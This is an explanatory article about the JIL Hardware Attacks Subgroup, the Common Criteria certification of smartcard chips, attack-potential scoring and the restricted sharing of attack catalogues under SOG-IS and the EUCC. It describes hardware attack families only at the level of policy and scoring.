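# The JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup and the restricted sharing of smartcard attack methods

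## Secure chips, invasive attacks and how Europe certifies them

The JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup (JHAS) is a closed European expert group on physical attacks against smartcards and similar devices. JIL stands for Joint Interpretation Library, a collection of documents in which European certification authorities explain how they apply a shared security standard. In the group, chip vendors, testing laboratories and certification authorities discuss how someone might break a secure chip and how much effort that would take. A guide to scoring the effort is public, but the detailed attack descriptions are not.

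A secure chip is a small computer designed to keep secrets from whoever is holding it. It puts a processor, memory and often dedicated encryption circuitry on a single piece of silicon, typically no larger than 25 square millimetres in a smartcard, according to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. The secrets are mostly cryptographic keys. A bank card uses its key to show that it is genuine, a SIM card uses one to identify the subscriber to the phone network, and the chip in a passport protects the holder's data and makes the document hard to clone. Anyone who extracts the key can make a copy that passes for the original.

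### Why the owner may be the attacker

A bank can keep its server behind a locked door, but whoever holds a bank card can spend as long as they like attacking it. Whether they have a reason to do so depends on what the key is worth to them, and for a long time it was worth very little. Anderson points out that someone who breaks into their own SIM card gains only the ability to charge calls to their own account. A salesman who pitched smartcards to him in 1986 argued that they were secure because the machinery to make them cost $20 million. Industry executives later told him that none of their customers would pay for serious security until about 1995.

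Satellite television changed this. Broadcasters gave each subscriber a card that computed the keys for the channels the subscriber had paid for. The signal covered most of Europe, but the broadcasters usually held film rights for only one or two countries, so viewers elsewhere often could not buy a card legally. This created a market for forged cards. In 1993 the broadcasters encrypted "Star Trek", which people across Europe had been picking up from British satellite channels for years, and this prompted many computer science and engineering students to look for vulnerabilities. The first large financial fraud reported to involve a cloned smartcard followed in early 1995. The card gave Portuguese farmers rebates on fuel, and the fraud brought in about $30 million.

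The damage from breaking a card depends on whether other cards share its keys. Pay-TV cards often did, so breaking one could let an attacker make any number of forgeries, whereas a thief who breaks a bank card can steal only from the account behind it. The Joint Interpretation Library's public rating guide, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), gives similar examples. An attack that takes a week is useless if the card holds only its own keys and the operator cancels them within days of a reported loss, but an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile if the card holds keys for the whole system.

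Governed AI chips are proposed AI accelerators with built-in functions such as location checks or usage limits. They would recreate the pay-TV problem on much larger processors, because the chip's owner may be the party that most wants those functions removed.

### Three families of attack

The rating guide sorts attacks under nine headings, some of them pure software. Most of the hardware headings draw on three families of technique.

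An invasive attack opens the chip and reads or alters its circuits directly. The attacker may probe the chip by placing a very fine needle on an internal wire and recording the signals there. Or the attacker may edit the circuit with a focused ion beam, a machine similar to an electron microscope that uses ions instead of electrons and can cut wires or lay down new ones. The semiconductor industry uses the same tools to test its own products. Invasive attacks often succeed or fail regardless of the program on the chip, so a software countermeasure may not help at all. *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard* (Lomne, 2016), a tutorial from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, puts the price of the equipment at $100,000 to $1 million and the time needed at several months or years for an attacker without access to the chip's layout.

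Fault injection, which the guide lists as perturbation, means disturbing a running chip so that it makes an error the attacker can use. The disturbance can be an abnormal voltage, temperature or clock signal, or energy from outside, such as laser light. The chip may then skip an instruction, read a wrong value from memory, or accept a PIN it should have refused. It may also return a faulty result from an encryption step, and an attacker who compares faulty results with correct ones can sometimes work out the key. Errors are easy to cause, but most are worthless to the attacker, who needs one during a security-sensitive operation. Lomne's prices for fault injection equipment are much lower, from several thousand dollars for the simplest voltage equipment to several tens of thousands for a laser.

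In a side-channel attack, the attacker lets the chip work normally and measures how long its operations take, how much power it draws or what electromagnetic radiation it gives off. These vary with the data inside the chip, so statistical analysis of many measurements can recover a key, usually without damaging the chip. The cryptographer Paul Kocher announced an efficient version, differential power analysis, in 1998. Every smartcard then on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable, according to *Tamper Resistance*, and the discovery held up the industry's development for a couple of years. Manufacturers had known since the 1980s that such attacks were possible in theory, but they had not had to face an attacker with a cheap way of carrying one out.

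Attackers often combine the families of attack. A power measurement can reveal when to inject a fault, and a circuit edit can disconnect the sensor that would have detected it. The guide therefore analyses the whole attack path, meaning every step from an untouched chip to a stolen secret. Defeating a sensor is usually only one of those steps.

### Common Criteria and AVA_VAN.5

Europe certifies secure chips under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. It descends from a European standard of the early 1990s and from Canadian and American ones. The requirements vary by product. Users or vendors specify what a product must protect, and the evaluation establishes whether it does.

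Much of that work is about conformity, with evaluators checking design documents, manuals, functional tests and the security of the vendor's sites. Five of the six classes of requirement in Lomne's account are of this sort. The other, vulnerability assessment, concerns whether somebody can break the product. Its levels run from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The top level requires resistance to attackers with high "attack potential", a points score for the total effort an attack needs. Smartcards and their chips normally have to reach AVA_VAN.5, while the security modules in personal computers have to reach AVA_VAN.4.

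A chip can pass AVA_VAN.5 even if the laboratory breaks it. Under the rules that Lomne sets out, the chip passes if every attack the laboratory tried either failed or needed enough effort to score at least 31 points. A certificate therefore indicates how hard it is to break the chip with the attacks the laboratory considered, and does not prove that the chip is unbreakable.

### One certification, from start to finish

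A vendor with a new chip first writes a security target, a document that defines what will be evaluated and against which requirements. The certification body, often a state agency (in France it is part of ANSSI), must approve that scope before work begins. The vendor then chooses an evaluation laboratory licensed by the certification body. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Guidance for smartcard evaluation* (2024) treats this as an ordinary purchase, made by tender or direct contact, with negotiable price, timetable and non-disclosure terms.

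The vendor also pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to keep the vendor happy. As a check on this, the certification body monitors the evaluation throughout, attends meetings and has to approve the laboratory's reports. In some countries the vendor pays the certification body too, though France treats certification as a free public service.

Next, the vendor hands over samples, design documents and source code. The laboratory visits the development and production sites, partly to judge how hard it would be for an outsider to steal that material. Evaluators start well ahead of a normal attacker. They can use the chip's layout to decide where to look, and because they already know the secret key, they can quickly tell whether a measurement contains any trace of it.

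The laboratory then attacks the chip. It must consider at least the examples in the public rating guide, and it chooses the relevant ones in agreement with the certification body. The guide also encourages laboratories to look for new attacks and variants. It estimates that testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 takes about three person-months, assuming the laboratory has already done its vulnerability analysis on paper. A laboratory may depart from this estimate if it gives the certification body its reasons. The estimate has not changed since the Common Criteria (2013) edition of the guide.

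Three person-months is much less than a patient, well-funded attacker could spend. Evaluators make up some of the difference by using the vendor's documents and by extrapolating. When they have solid measurements but no time to finish an attack, they may estimate how long the rest would take. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much this narrows the gap, and it probably varies with the attack. Knowing the key saves a great deal of time in a side-channel test but helps much less with an attack that nobody in the laboratory has thought of.

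The laboratory writes up its findings and scores in an evaluation technical report. The vendor can challenge a score, and if the parties cannot agree, the certification body decides. If the product passes, the certification body issues the certificate and a certification report.

Few people buy the bare chip, however. A card vendor adds an operating system and a payment application, then has the finished bank card certified, relying on the chip's existing certificate. This is called composite evaluation, and it can have more layers. In one of Lomne's examples, a chip maker certifies a chip, one vendor certifies an operating system on top of it, and another vendor certifies a biometric passport application on top of both. The laboratory that tested the chip prepares a special version of its report for those who evaluate the later products. The guide allows one to three person-months of AVA_VAN.5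 testing for a composite product. Composite evaluation spares laboratories from attacking the same chip from scratch for every card, but a weakness the first laboratory missed can end up in every card and passport that uses the chip.

Certificates can also become outdated. Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020), a paper from the smartcard industry's association, conceded that certificates at the time showed only that a product had met its requirements at one moment. Current EU rules allow an unchanged product to be reassessed when the threats to it have changed, and a certification body should withdraw the certificate if the product no longer passes.

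### SOG-IS, the EUCC and the need for matching laboratories

For years, European states recognised these certificates across borders under the SOG-IS (Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security) agreement, and JHAS developed under it. Its successor is the EUCC, the EU cybersecurity certification scheme based on Common Criteria, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) established in January 2024. The new scheme kept much of the old approach. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, closely follows the Joint Interpretation Library's rating guide. An amending regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), made this second EUCC version of the guide applicable to new evaluations. The scheme covers products including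 passports, SIM cards, electronic signature devices and the cards that record truck drivers' hours.

Mutual recognition works only if certificates from different laboratories mean the same thing. Suppose laboratory A knows an attack that breaks a certain chip for 25 points of effort, and laboratory B has never heard of it. The chip would fail at A but pass at B, which is acting in good faith, and the vendor would receive the same AVA_VAN.5 certificate that A would give a sounder chip. A ministry in another country may then rely on that certificate when buying passports. Since vendors choose the laboratory, B would even attract business by not knowing the attack.

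A buyer cannot tell from the grade alone whether two laboratories tested to the same standard. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, an online tool that sets certification records side by side, shows two French certificates for products from Oberthur Technologies and NXP Semiconductors, both at AVA_VAN.5. Thales-CEACI was the laboratory for one, dated 2009, and CEA-Leti for the other, dated 2017. Nothing suggests that either did a poor job, but the shared grade is informative only if both worked from the best attacks known at the time and scored them alike. A presentation at the smartcard conference CARDIS (2012) listed consistency between national schemes, laboratories and individual evaluations among the challenges for Common Criteria, especially as more countries began to issue certificates.

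The rating guide partly addresses this by setting a minimum list of attacks for every laboratory and making certification bodies responsible for harmonising practice within and between countries. But the list only outlines each attack, and the Joint Interpretation Library refers readers to the certification bodies for detailed descriptions and rating examples. No laboratory can mount a serious attack on a modern chip from a few paragraphs of outline, so it has to get the working detail another way. Vendors, laboratories and certification bodies discuss that detail in JHAS.

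## The Hardware Attacks Subgroup: members, documents and access rules

JHAS works mainly on one public text, the rating guide, so the guide's history is also a partial history of the group. Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013), version 2.9 of the guide, lists the changes since version 1.1 of July 2002. Most were technical, such as rules on the use of special test samples, added in 2007, and a chapter on keeping a card's applications apart, added in 2013.

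The April 2006 revision made the guide mandatory, so laboratories had to apply it, unlike the Common Criteria supporting documents that only offer guidance. Countries outside Europe then recognise the resulting certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), an agreement among countries that use the standard. A laboratory in Japan that wanted this recognition for a smartcard therefore had to score attacks by rules that Europeans had written.

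JHAS was active by 2006, when Thomas Schröder of the German company T-Systems gave a conference talk on its behalf. In the talk, *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*, he worked through sample scores for several attacks. He wanted laboratories to pursue comparable goals in their penetration tests and reach comparable ratings, with certification bodies keeping control of the results. He also wanted a common understanding of how to rate composite products.

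Five government agencies, from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom, contributed to the 2013 edition. They worked together in the Joint Interpretation Working Group (JIWG), which harmonised how European countries applied Common Criteria. In the acknowledgments, the agencies thank "several smart card vendors, evaluation labs, and other companies" organised in two groups, JHAS and the International Security Certification Initiative (ISCI), an industry forum on smartcard evaluation. The Joint Interpretation Library's 2024 edition still credits both groups.

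The agencies had the final say over the rules. *組込システムに対するセキュリティ評価技術の研究開発* (2010), a poster from the Japanese state research institute AIST, described JHAS as proposing the criteria for evaluating chips and the JIWG as setting them. That fits JHAS's name as a subgroup of the agencies' committee, although the subgroup probably had most of the technical knowledge.

### Who runs JHAS and who sits in it

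The industry association Eurosmart now operates the group. Its web page *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* calls JHAS an "industry-led expert group" from SOG-IS. Eurosmart also operates WG-1, ISCI's first working group. According to Eurosmart's *Committees and Task forces*, WG-1 deals with how to evaluate technologies under Common Criteria, while JHAS interprets the rating method and monitors the latest attack paths.

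Laurent di Russo of the chipmaker STMicroelectronics directs JHAS. He has worked at the company for 25 years and leads the department that gets its secure connectivity products certified, according to interviews published by ENISA (2025). His team manages more than 50 certifications, and STMicroelectronics was the first company to obtain a certificate under the EUCC. He therefore knows the certification process well, and his employer has a direct interest in how the group scores attacks.

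Because the pass mark is 31 points, a vendor gains when the group agrees that an attack takes a lot of effort. But a vendor that has already built a defence against a technique may be happy for the group to rate it as easy and well known, because competitors' chips will then fail. The main safeguard is the authority of the certification bodies, which settle disputed scores and decide when an attack has become established enough that inventing it no longer earns points. How well this works depends on whether their staff know enough to overrule the vendors and laboratories.

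Eurosmart lists several kinds of member:

- experts from the SOG-IS certification bodies
- certification schemes and bodies with a liaison to the group
- evaluation laboratories
- developers
- end users

The page describes the members as coming from around the world. It names the director but none of the member organisations, so an outsider cannot tell from it how many seats the vendors hold or which countries take part.

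Laboratories attend the subgroup to learn about attacks that others have found, so that they avoid passing a chip that a rival laboratory could break. In return, they share some of what they have learned from carrying out attacks on current chips. They lose a commercial advantage when they share a technique that nobody else knows. The rules for chip laboratories reflect the value of this knowledge by requiring them to protect their own know-how, along with the vendor's samples and information, when they use outside facilities.

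Vendors can explain how their countermeasures work and which steps of an attack are difficult in practice. They also get early warning of new attacks. Chips take a long time to design, and a vendor that first learns of an attack when the laboratory tries it may have to change the silicon. Certification bodies need the technical knowledge of vendors and laboratories. They also need a common view of each attack to keep mutual recognition working.

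End users, such as the organisations that issue cards, know what a successful attack would cost them. The 2013 smartcard guide shows their influence. Version 3.1 of Common Criteria stopped distinguishing between working out an attack for the first time and repeating it on another device from instructions, but the guide kept the distinction because the people relying on certificates needed it to manage their risks. An attack that is very expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to repeat is a serious problem for a bank.

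### The public guide and the restricted catalogue

The public guide is backed by an unpublished catalogue of detailed attack descriptions. In his talk, Schröder called it "Attack Methods for Smartcards and Related Products" and listed its eleven headings, which run from physical attacks and ways of defeating sensors to flaws in random number generators and attacks on the card's software. The ten chapters of attack examples in the 2013 guide follow almost the same order, but combine the three headings on power and electromagnetic measurements and add a chapter on isolating applets, the small applications that share a card. The public guide therefore seems to be an outline of the restricted catalogue, at least in its structure. It shows which kinds of attack the group considers but omits the detail needed to carry them out.

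His sample ratings partly show what that detail is for. For each attack, he described what the attacker does, what the attack achieves and who could carry it out, then scored each factor. He also specified how a laboratory should prove its claim. For a probing attack, evaluators had to capture the signal on one line and show that they could reach the others. For power analysis, evaluators who already knew the key could work out how much of it an attacker would still have to guess. An agreed standard of proof helps prevent disagreements between laboratories that use the same scoring table, such as when one accepts a single captured signal as a complete attack and the other does not.

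Schröder used theoretical designs with already public countermeasures instead of real products, partly to bring out the general steps of an attack and partly to "protect the properties of hardware developers". Secrecy about attack methods thus also serves a commercial purpose, since a full account of an attack on a real chip would not only help criminals but also show competitors how the chip works. These two concerns can lead to different rules. A vendor may want to keep its layout secret from other members of JHAS as well as from the public, whereas a general attack technique is useful to the group only if the members share it.

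Evaluators could use the examples as a starting point but could not simply copy a score from them. Schröder told them to run penetration tests wherever they could not fully assess an attack by studying the design. They also had to demonstrate that the attack applied to the product they were evaluating.

The talk gives no confidentiality marking for the catalogue and no list of its recipients. The public guide refers readers to the certification bodies, so those bodies presumably control who receives the detailed material, at least within their own countries. The collection may have changed its name and contents since 2006, but some version appears to remain in use, since Eurosmart still refers to "attack catalogues" as part of maintaining the EUCC.

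### How laboratories and foreign schemes gain access

A laboratory must first show that it can evaluate chips. Common Criteria's *Requirements to perform Integrated Circuit Evaluations* (2013) sets out what certification bodies should look for when licensing a laboratory. Evaluators must understand semiconductor physics, circuit design and chip manufacturing, and be able to read the chip's schematics and source code. They also need practical experience of attacks and should, in principle, be able to invent new ones.

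The laboratory also needs unrestricted access to the necessary equipment, though it does not have to own the most expensive machines. It can rent time on a focused ion beam or a scanning electron microscope, for example, as long as one of its evaluators is present and instructs the operators. According to the requirements, an evaluator needs years of relevant experience and cannot learn the work through short-term training.

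The main text does not require a laboratory to have a seat in JHAS or a copy of the restricted catalogue to get a licence. In practice, a laboratory would struggle without that information, because its certification body will compare its results with those of laboratories that may know more. A new laboratory therefore depends on a certification body willing to share the details, or on experienced staff hired from an established laboratory.

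The incumbents also helped set the entry requirements. The acknowledgments in the 2013 document name the same five agencies and thank the same companies in ISCI and JHAS as those in the rating guide. This was reasonable, because few other people knew what the work involved. But existing laboratories benefit when strict requirements keep competitors out, so it matters that a public agency makes the licensing decision.

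Under the EUCC, a national accreditation body assesses a laboratory's competence. To work at the "high" assurance level, which includes AVA_VAN.5, the laboratory also needs authorisation from the national cybersecurity certification authority. Applus+, which has carried out Common Criteria evaluations since 2006, told ENISA that this authorisation was complex because it was new to both the company and the authority. Red Alert Labs, a French company founded in 2017, has qualified for the lower "substantial" level. Its founder, Roland Atoui, said he had joined several expert groups, including Eurosmart and the ENISA working group that drafted the scheme. Neither company described how it obtains attack information, but Atoui's account suggests that new entrants see joining such groups as part of becoming a laboratory.

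The new scheme may also change who holds the restricted material. Certification bodies under SOG-IS were often state agencies, but EU law now allows private ones. Applus+ told ENISA that the Netherlands relies on private certification bodies even for certificates at the high level. If private bodies take over this role from state agencies, they will need the detailed attack descriptions too. The Commission's draft EUCC rules required certification bodies working at the high level to take effective measures to protect sensitive information. In its 2023 comments, Eurosmart welcomed the idea but asked who would audit compliance and what the penalty for breaches would be.

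Japan is the best-documented case of a country outside Europe trying to get into JHAS. In 2010, AIST complained that Europe's long experience had given it a monopoly on evaluating chip security, and that European control of the criteria had created a large barrier for Japanese companies. Japan's economy ministry and its Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) responded by leading the creation of a chip security association. The association had a section on Common Criteria evaluation, ICSS-JC, which AIST's diagram shows in liaison with JHAS.

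A liaison gave Japan a channel to the group, but Japanese evaluators still had to learn how to carry out the attacks. IPA's *JISEC-Evaluation and Certification[Hardware]* reports that the agency, which is Japan's certification body, trained in hardware vulnerability analysis at European evaluation laboratories. IPA has also worked with others on sample smartcards for testing laboratories' competence at penetration testing. These cards let a certification body check a laboratory's skills on a known target instead of relying on the laboratory's description of its methods.

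None of this shows what a foreign liaison body receives from JHAS, or whether it may pass the material on to laboratories in its own country. Japan's experience does suggest that access took more than a request for a document, since it took several years and involved government support, personal training and a recognised partner organisation.

GlobalPlatform, a standards body for secure digital devices, requires members of its attack-expert group to sign a non-disclosure agreement and supply a public key (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*). Eurosmart's page on JHAS lists no comparable rules.

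### From SOG-IS to the EUCC

The EUCC was to replace the national schemes under SOG-IS, which left JHAS without an obvious legal basis. The draft rules that the Commission published in 2023 referred to specialised subgroups of the European Cybersecurity Certification Group (ECCG), which is made up of representatives of the national authorities, but contained little about how the new scheme would keep its technical documents up to date.

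Eurosmart worried that this would leave no proper place for the industry experts in the Joint Interpretation Library's working groups. An ENISA working group had already proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) to keep those groups going, and Eurosmart asked whether that was still an option. It suggested adding "public-private technical working groups" to the text. If only national authorities sat in the new subgroups, companies might be less willing to contribute, and the authorities would lose access to much of the expertise the rating guide depends on.

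Under the draft, a national authority that received a vulnerability analysis of a certified product had to pass it to all the other national authorities and to ENISA. Eurosmart also wanted to limit this sharing to the authorities affected, on a need-to-know basis. That would reduce the risk of a leak, but it could keep a warning from a country that needed it. Attack techniques often work on several chips, and an authority can't judge whether a problem affects its own products unless it knows about the problem.

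After the Commission adopted the scheme, Eurosmart (2024) welcomed it and again called for a collaborative approach to implementing it. The EUCC ISAC, which the industry had wanted, has existed as a legal entity under Belgian law since early 2024. Its administrator, Pierre-Jean Verrando, told ENISA that it had about 50 members and had grown out of a Commission recommendation. The ISAC mainly drafts and updates the scheme's technical documents in working groups, which members join according to their interests. A subgroup of the ECCG reviews the drafts.

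Verrando said that membership was open to companies that certify products under the EUCC or are preparing to do so, and that the ISAC was also looking for end users and other organisations. The joining instructions in the same ENISA publication are stricter, requiring a company to certify its product in Europe under the EUCC and to meet further conditions on motivation and experience. Neither version makes clear whether evaluation laboratories can join, although JHAS could not do its work without them.

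The relationship between the two groups is also unclear. The original proposal was for the ISAC to preserve the existing working groups, which would include JHAS. But Verrando did not mention JHAS in his ENISA interview, and Eurosmart still describes it as a SOG-IS group that Eurosmart operates. JHAS may have kept its separate membership and confidentiality arrangements while the ISAC prepares documents for the EU authorities. That would make sense, because a company can help edit a certification guide without seeing the latest methods for breaking a competitor's chip.

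The Commission had not settled the ISAC's role either. Camille Dornier, a legal officer there, told ENISA in 2025 that the ECCG subgroup was still exploring how to work with outside experts and that the ISAC was one option. Industry had created the ISAC to take on the work, but the authorities had not committed to using it, so the feared gap remained partly open.

ENISA created its edition of the rating guide in October 2022 and revised it in June 2023 to match the latest Joint Interpretation Library version. Verrando saw no real difference in policy between SOG-IS and the EUCC. The procedure for updating the guide, however, became much more burdensome. The EUCC regulation itself lists the guide as a "state-of-the-art document", so to make a new version binding, the Commission must amend the regulation with the involvement of a committee of member states. Eurosmart warned in 2023 that this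 would slow updates. Attack techniques can change faster than EU legislation, so a laboratory that has learned of a new attack through JHAS may wait a long time for the official guide to include it.

### The proposed right to withhold technical documents

The Commission now wants to change this procedure. On 20 January 2026 it presented *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a proposal to replace the 2019 law behind the EU's certification schemes. The proposal describes the certification framework's implementation as stalled and aims for faster procedures, better maintenance and more transparency. The European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must agree on a text before it can become law, and they may change it considerably.

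One change would move much of the technical detail into "technical specifications", which ENISA could update more quickly than the Commission can amend a regulation. Eurosmart supports this in its *Response to the Public Consultation*. It says ENISA would publish the specifications on its website "except where security concerns justify restricted access", and gives the EUCC's attack catalogues as an example of material that needs protection because they describe attack methods.

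The exception could give the restricted catalogue a firmer legal position. At present the public guide is part of the EU scheme, while the details behind it come from expert groups and certification bodies. Under the proposal, ENISA might be able to issue a detailed catalogue as an official specification without publishing it. Every authorised laboratory would then have a stronger argument for receiving the same version, which would help laboratories reach matching results. But vendors' products could also fail on the basis of an official text that the vendors were not allowed to read. The effect would depend largely on who decides that a document is too sensitive to publish and who can obtain it.

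Eurosmart wants the attack methods kept secret but the process made more open. It asks for regular consultation when ENISA relies on its own working groups, to avoid "overly closed or opaque processes", and for a record of how outside contributions affect the rules. These aims are compatible because a group can publish its membership, entry conditions and the dates of its decisions without explaining how to extract a key. Eurosmart could itself publish more of this information about JHAS than it does.

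Eurosmart also has an interest in who does the work. It argues that ENISA should keep and actively use the EUCC ISAC, and set up new working groups mainly where no suitable community exists. It raised the same model when it discussed the revision with the Commission at its general assembly. It wants ENISA to choose experts primarily for their technical competence, and warns that requirements for balanced participation should not deter the best-qualified people. This concern is reasonable for a subject as specialised as chip attacks, but choosing experts this way would also favour the companies and laboratories already in the existing groups, since they have had the best opportunities to acquire the competence.

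Eurosmart wants the ECCG and the member states to remain closely involved in developing and reviewing the technical specifications. That would preserve the basic arrangement of the SOG-IS years, in which industry experts supplied most of the detail and public authorities approved the rules.

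## How a new attack is scored and when it counts as known

When a laboratory breaks a chip, the certificate depends on how many points the attack scores under the public rating guide. ENISA's version 2 of the guide has applied to new EUCC certifications since 29 December 2025. The European Commission lets evaluations that had already started by then keep the earlier version. The points and pass marks match those in the Joint Interpretation Library's (JIL) version 3.2.1 of February 2024. The ENISA and JIL editions differ mainly in who settles open questions, including when an attack counts as known.

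### Two phases and six factors

Evaluators score an attack in two phases. Identification is the work of creating the attack and showing that it succeeds on the chip, including building any special equipment. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another copy of the chip. Evaluators score the whole attack path, however many steps it has, using six factors, then add the points from both phases.

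| Factor | Levels, with points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the chip | public information 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; critical+ earns 9 for identification and counts as not practical for exploitation |
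| Access to samples | under 10 chips 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | none 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 |
| Open samples | public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

Elapsed time is the estimated time the attack would take, which may be much longer than the laboratory spent on it. Evaluators can reach the "over four months" level only by extrapolating, and they must support the extrapolation with measurements rather than a hunch or a lucky success.

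A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings that a manual describes. An expert can also invent attacks, build one from a newly published paper or patent, or adapt a complex one to a new chip. The ability to operate a difficult machine can also qualify someone as an expert. ENISA's example is the focused ion beam, which it says takes an expert even when the attack is simple and well established. The "multiple experts" level applies only when an attack needs people from strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

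The knowledge factor measures how closely the vendor guards the information an attacker needs. In Lomne's examples, a datasheet that customers receive under a non-disclosure agreement is restricted, a design description is sensitive, and source code is critical. The top level, critical+, covers information that only a few people can access, and outsiders can usually review it only on the vendor's premises. A vendor with poor security cannot claim the higher levels, so the laboratory's site visits affect the score.

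Access to samples matters because an attack may destroy several chips before it works, or may succeed on only some of them. The guide treats an attack as not practical if it needs more than a set number of chips. For identification, the limit is the lower of 2,000 chips and $n/(1+(\log n)^2)$, where $n$ is the number of chips the vendor expects to make and the logarithm is to base 10. For exploitation, it is the lower of 500 chips and $n/(1+(\log n)^3)$. If the vendor expects to make 20,000 chips, the limits are 1,025 and 248. If the vendor claims the chip's package as part of its protection, a package that is hard to remove adds up to two points for identification and four for exploitation.

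Equipment falls into classes mainly by purchase price. Equipment up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and above that is bespoke. The guide says the classes will probably change as tools become cheaper. When an attack needs several types of equipment, evaluators normally count only the highest class. They do the same for expertise and knowledge.

A total of 31 or more means the chip resists attackers with high attack potential, as AVA_VAN.5 requires. Totals of 25 to 30 count as moderate, 21 to 24 as enhanced-basic and 16 to 20 as basic. Lower totals get no rating. If any factor is not practical, the attack counts as high regardless of the other factors.

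Lomne gives the example of a side-channel attack on an encryption circuit with no countermeasures. Working out the attack takes 10,000 measurements, or about three hours, and ten minutes of analysis. This scores 1 point for time, 5 for an expert attacker and 3 for specialised equipment, for a subtotal of 9. Repeating the attack takes 1,000 measurements and about 20 minutes, and scores 2 points for a proficient attacker and 4 for equipment. The total is 15, so the circuit gets no rating.

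His next example adds an irregular clock and random masking of the data. The evaluator now needs a million measurements and about eleven days to identify the attack, and more than three days to repeat it. The two countermeasures raise the points for time alone from 1 to 7 under the guide's table.

Evaluators still have to use judgement. Elsewhere in the tutorial, Lomne suggests rating someone who applies a known side-channel attack as proficient, but in the first example he gives the attacker an expert's 5 points for a standard form of analysis. A proficient rating would have cut the total to 12. That wouldn't change the result for such a weak circuit, but three points can easily decide the result for a chip near the pass mark.

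A chip can fail even if the attack requires expensive equipment. ENISA expects any attack that needs bespoke equipment to be rated at least moderate. However, if a single expert needs a bespoke machine and just under a month for each phase, and uses only public information, the attack scores 29 and the chip fails.

### Why the guide assumes a shared script

The guide assumes that one attacker works out the attack and a different one repeats it. The first attacker writes a script with step-by-step instructions that cover the equipment, the mathematics and details such as exactly where and when to aim a laser. The guide calls this a worst case because rival criminal groups may not share a profitable method. This assumption matches the case where somebody puts the script on the internet.

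The assumption lowers the score for exploitation. The second attacker does not have to search for the right spot on the chip, and may only need to measure a time interval, whereas the first attacker had to reverse-engineer a circuit. The script also normally contains any confidential information the attack needs, so the exploitation score rarely includes points for knowledge.

The reduction is greatest when every chip contains the same master key. Once the first attacker has extracted the key, the script can include it, and exploitation usually earns no points. The vendor then needs all 31 points from identification, which is how the scoring accounts for the pay-TV problem.

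However, the guide sets no minimum score for exploitation. An attack scores 25 for identification if identifying it takes over a month, multiple experts, critical information and several bespoke machines. If a proficient person with specialised equipment can then repeat it in under an hour, exploitation adds 6, and the chip passes with exactly 31. The laboratory's report will show how easy the attack is to repeat, but a buyer who sees only "AVA_VAN.5" will not know.

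### When an attack becomes mature

A laboratory that invents an attack can use it again on other chips. If evaluators counted the time spent inventing it in every later evaluation, an old and familiar attack would go on scoring as though it were new. If they never counted it, a chip could fail because of a technique that nobody outside one laboratory could reproduce. The maturity rule deals with this by fixing a date on which the invention stops earning points:

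1. A laboratory develops a new type of attack, perhaps building new equipment for it. The time and expertise this takes count towards identification.
2. While the attack is still new, evaluators who use it on other chips can continue to count that development effort.
3. The relevant certification body decides on a date when the attack no longer counts as new, and the other certification bodies align with it.
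4. From then on, evaluators count only the time and expertise needed to apply the established attack to the chip in front of them.

The Joint Interpretation Library's edition calls such an attack "mature" and has JHAS harmonise the date. ENISA's edition has the same rule without the word "mature", and has the date harmonised "under the EUCC scheme" without naming a group. The rule gives no criteria for choosing the date, for instance whether an attack matures when a second laboratory reproduces it, when a researcher publishes it or when criminals start using it.

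An invented example shows how much the date can matter. Schröder's sample probing attack on a chip without countermeasures scored 23 points, and he named an active shield, a layer of monitored wiring over the circuit, as one way to raise the score. Suppose a vendor adds such a shield and a laboratory then finds a new way to probe through it. Specialists in hardware manipulation and reverse engineering take over a month to develop the attack, using restricted documents and a high-end focused ion beam. One expert using their script and the same kind of machine can repeat it in under a week. The attack takes fewer than ten chips and no open samples, so those factors add no points.

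| Factor | Identification while new | Identification once mature | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | over a month, 5 | under a week, 2 | under a week, 4 |
| Expertise | multiple experts, 7 | expert, 5 | expert, 4 |
| Knowledge of the chip | restricted, 2 | restricted, 2 | in the script, 0 |
| Equipment | bespoke, 5 | bespoke, 5 | bespoke, 6 |
| Phase total | 19 | 14 | 14 |

While the attack is new, it scores 19 points for identification and 14 for exploitation, a total of 33, and the chip passes AVA_VAN.5. After the maturity date, one expert can apply the established method in under a week, so identification drops to 14 and the total to 28. The chip now fails AVA_VAN.5, although neither its hardware nor the cost of the machine has changed. It would still meet AVA_VAN.4, which requires 25 points.

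Maturity lowers some chips' scores less than others, because adapting the attack to a particular design can still take a lot of work. If the expert in this example needed over a month to adapt the mature attack, identification would score 5 points for time instead of 2, and the chip would pass with 31. A dispute about a mature attack can therefore be about which part of the work was invention and which part was adaptation.

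Keeping the design secret can also help a chip pass. If the attack needed critical rather than restricted information, the mature total would be 32, which passes. With sensitive information it would be 30, one point short. Two vendors could therefore sell equally vulnerable circuits and get different results because one protects its design files better. That makes sense if the files stay secret, but if they leak, the chip loses that part of its protection.

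If every copy of the chip contained the same master key and the attack revealed it, the chip would fail even before the maturity date. Exploitation would add no points, leaving a total of 19, which is only a basic rating.

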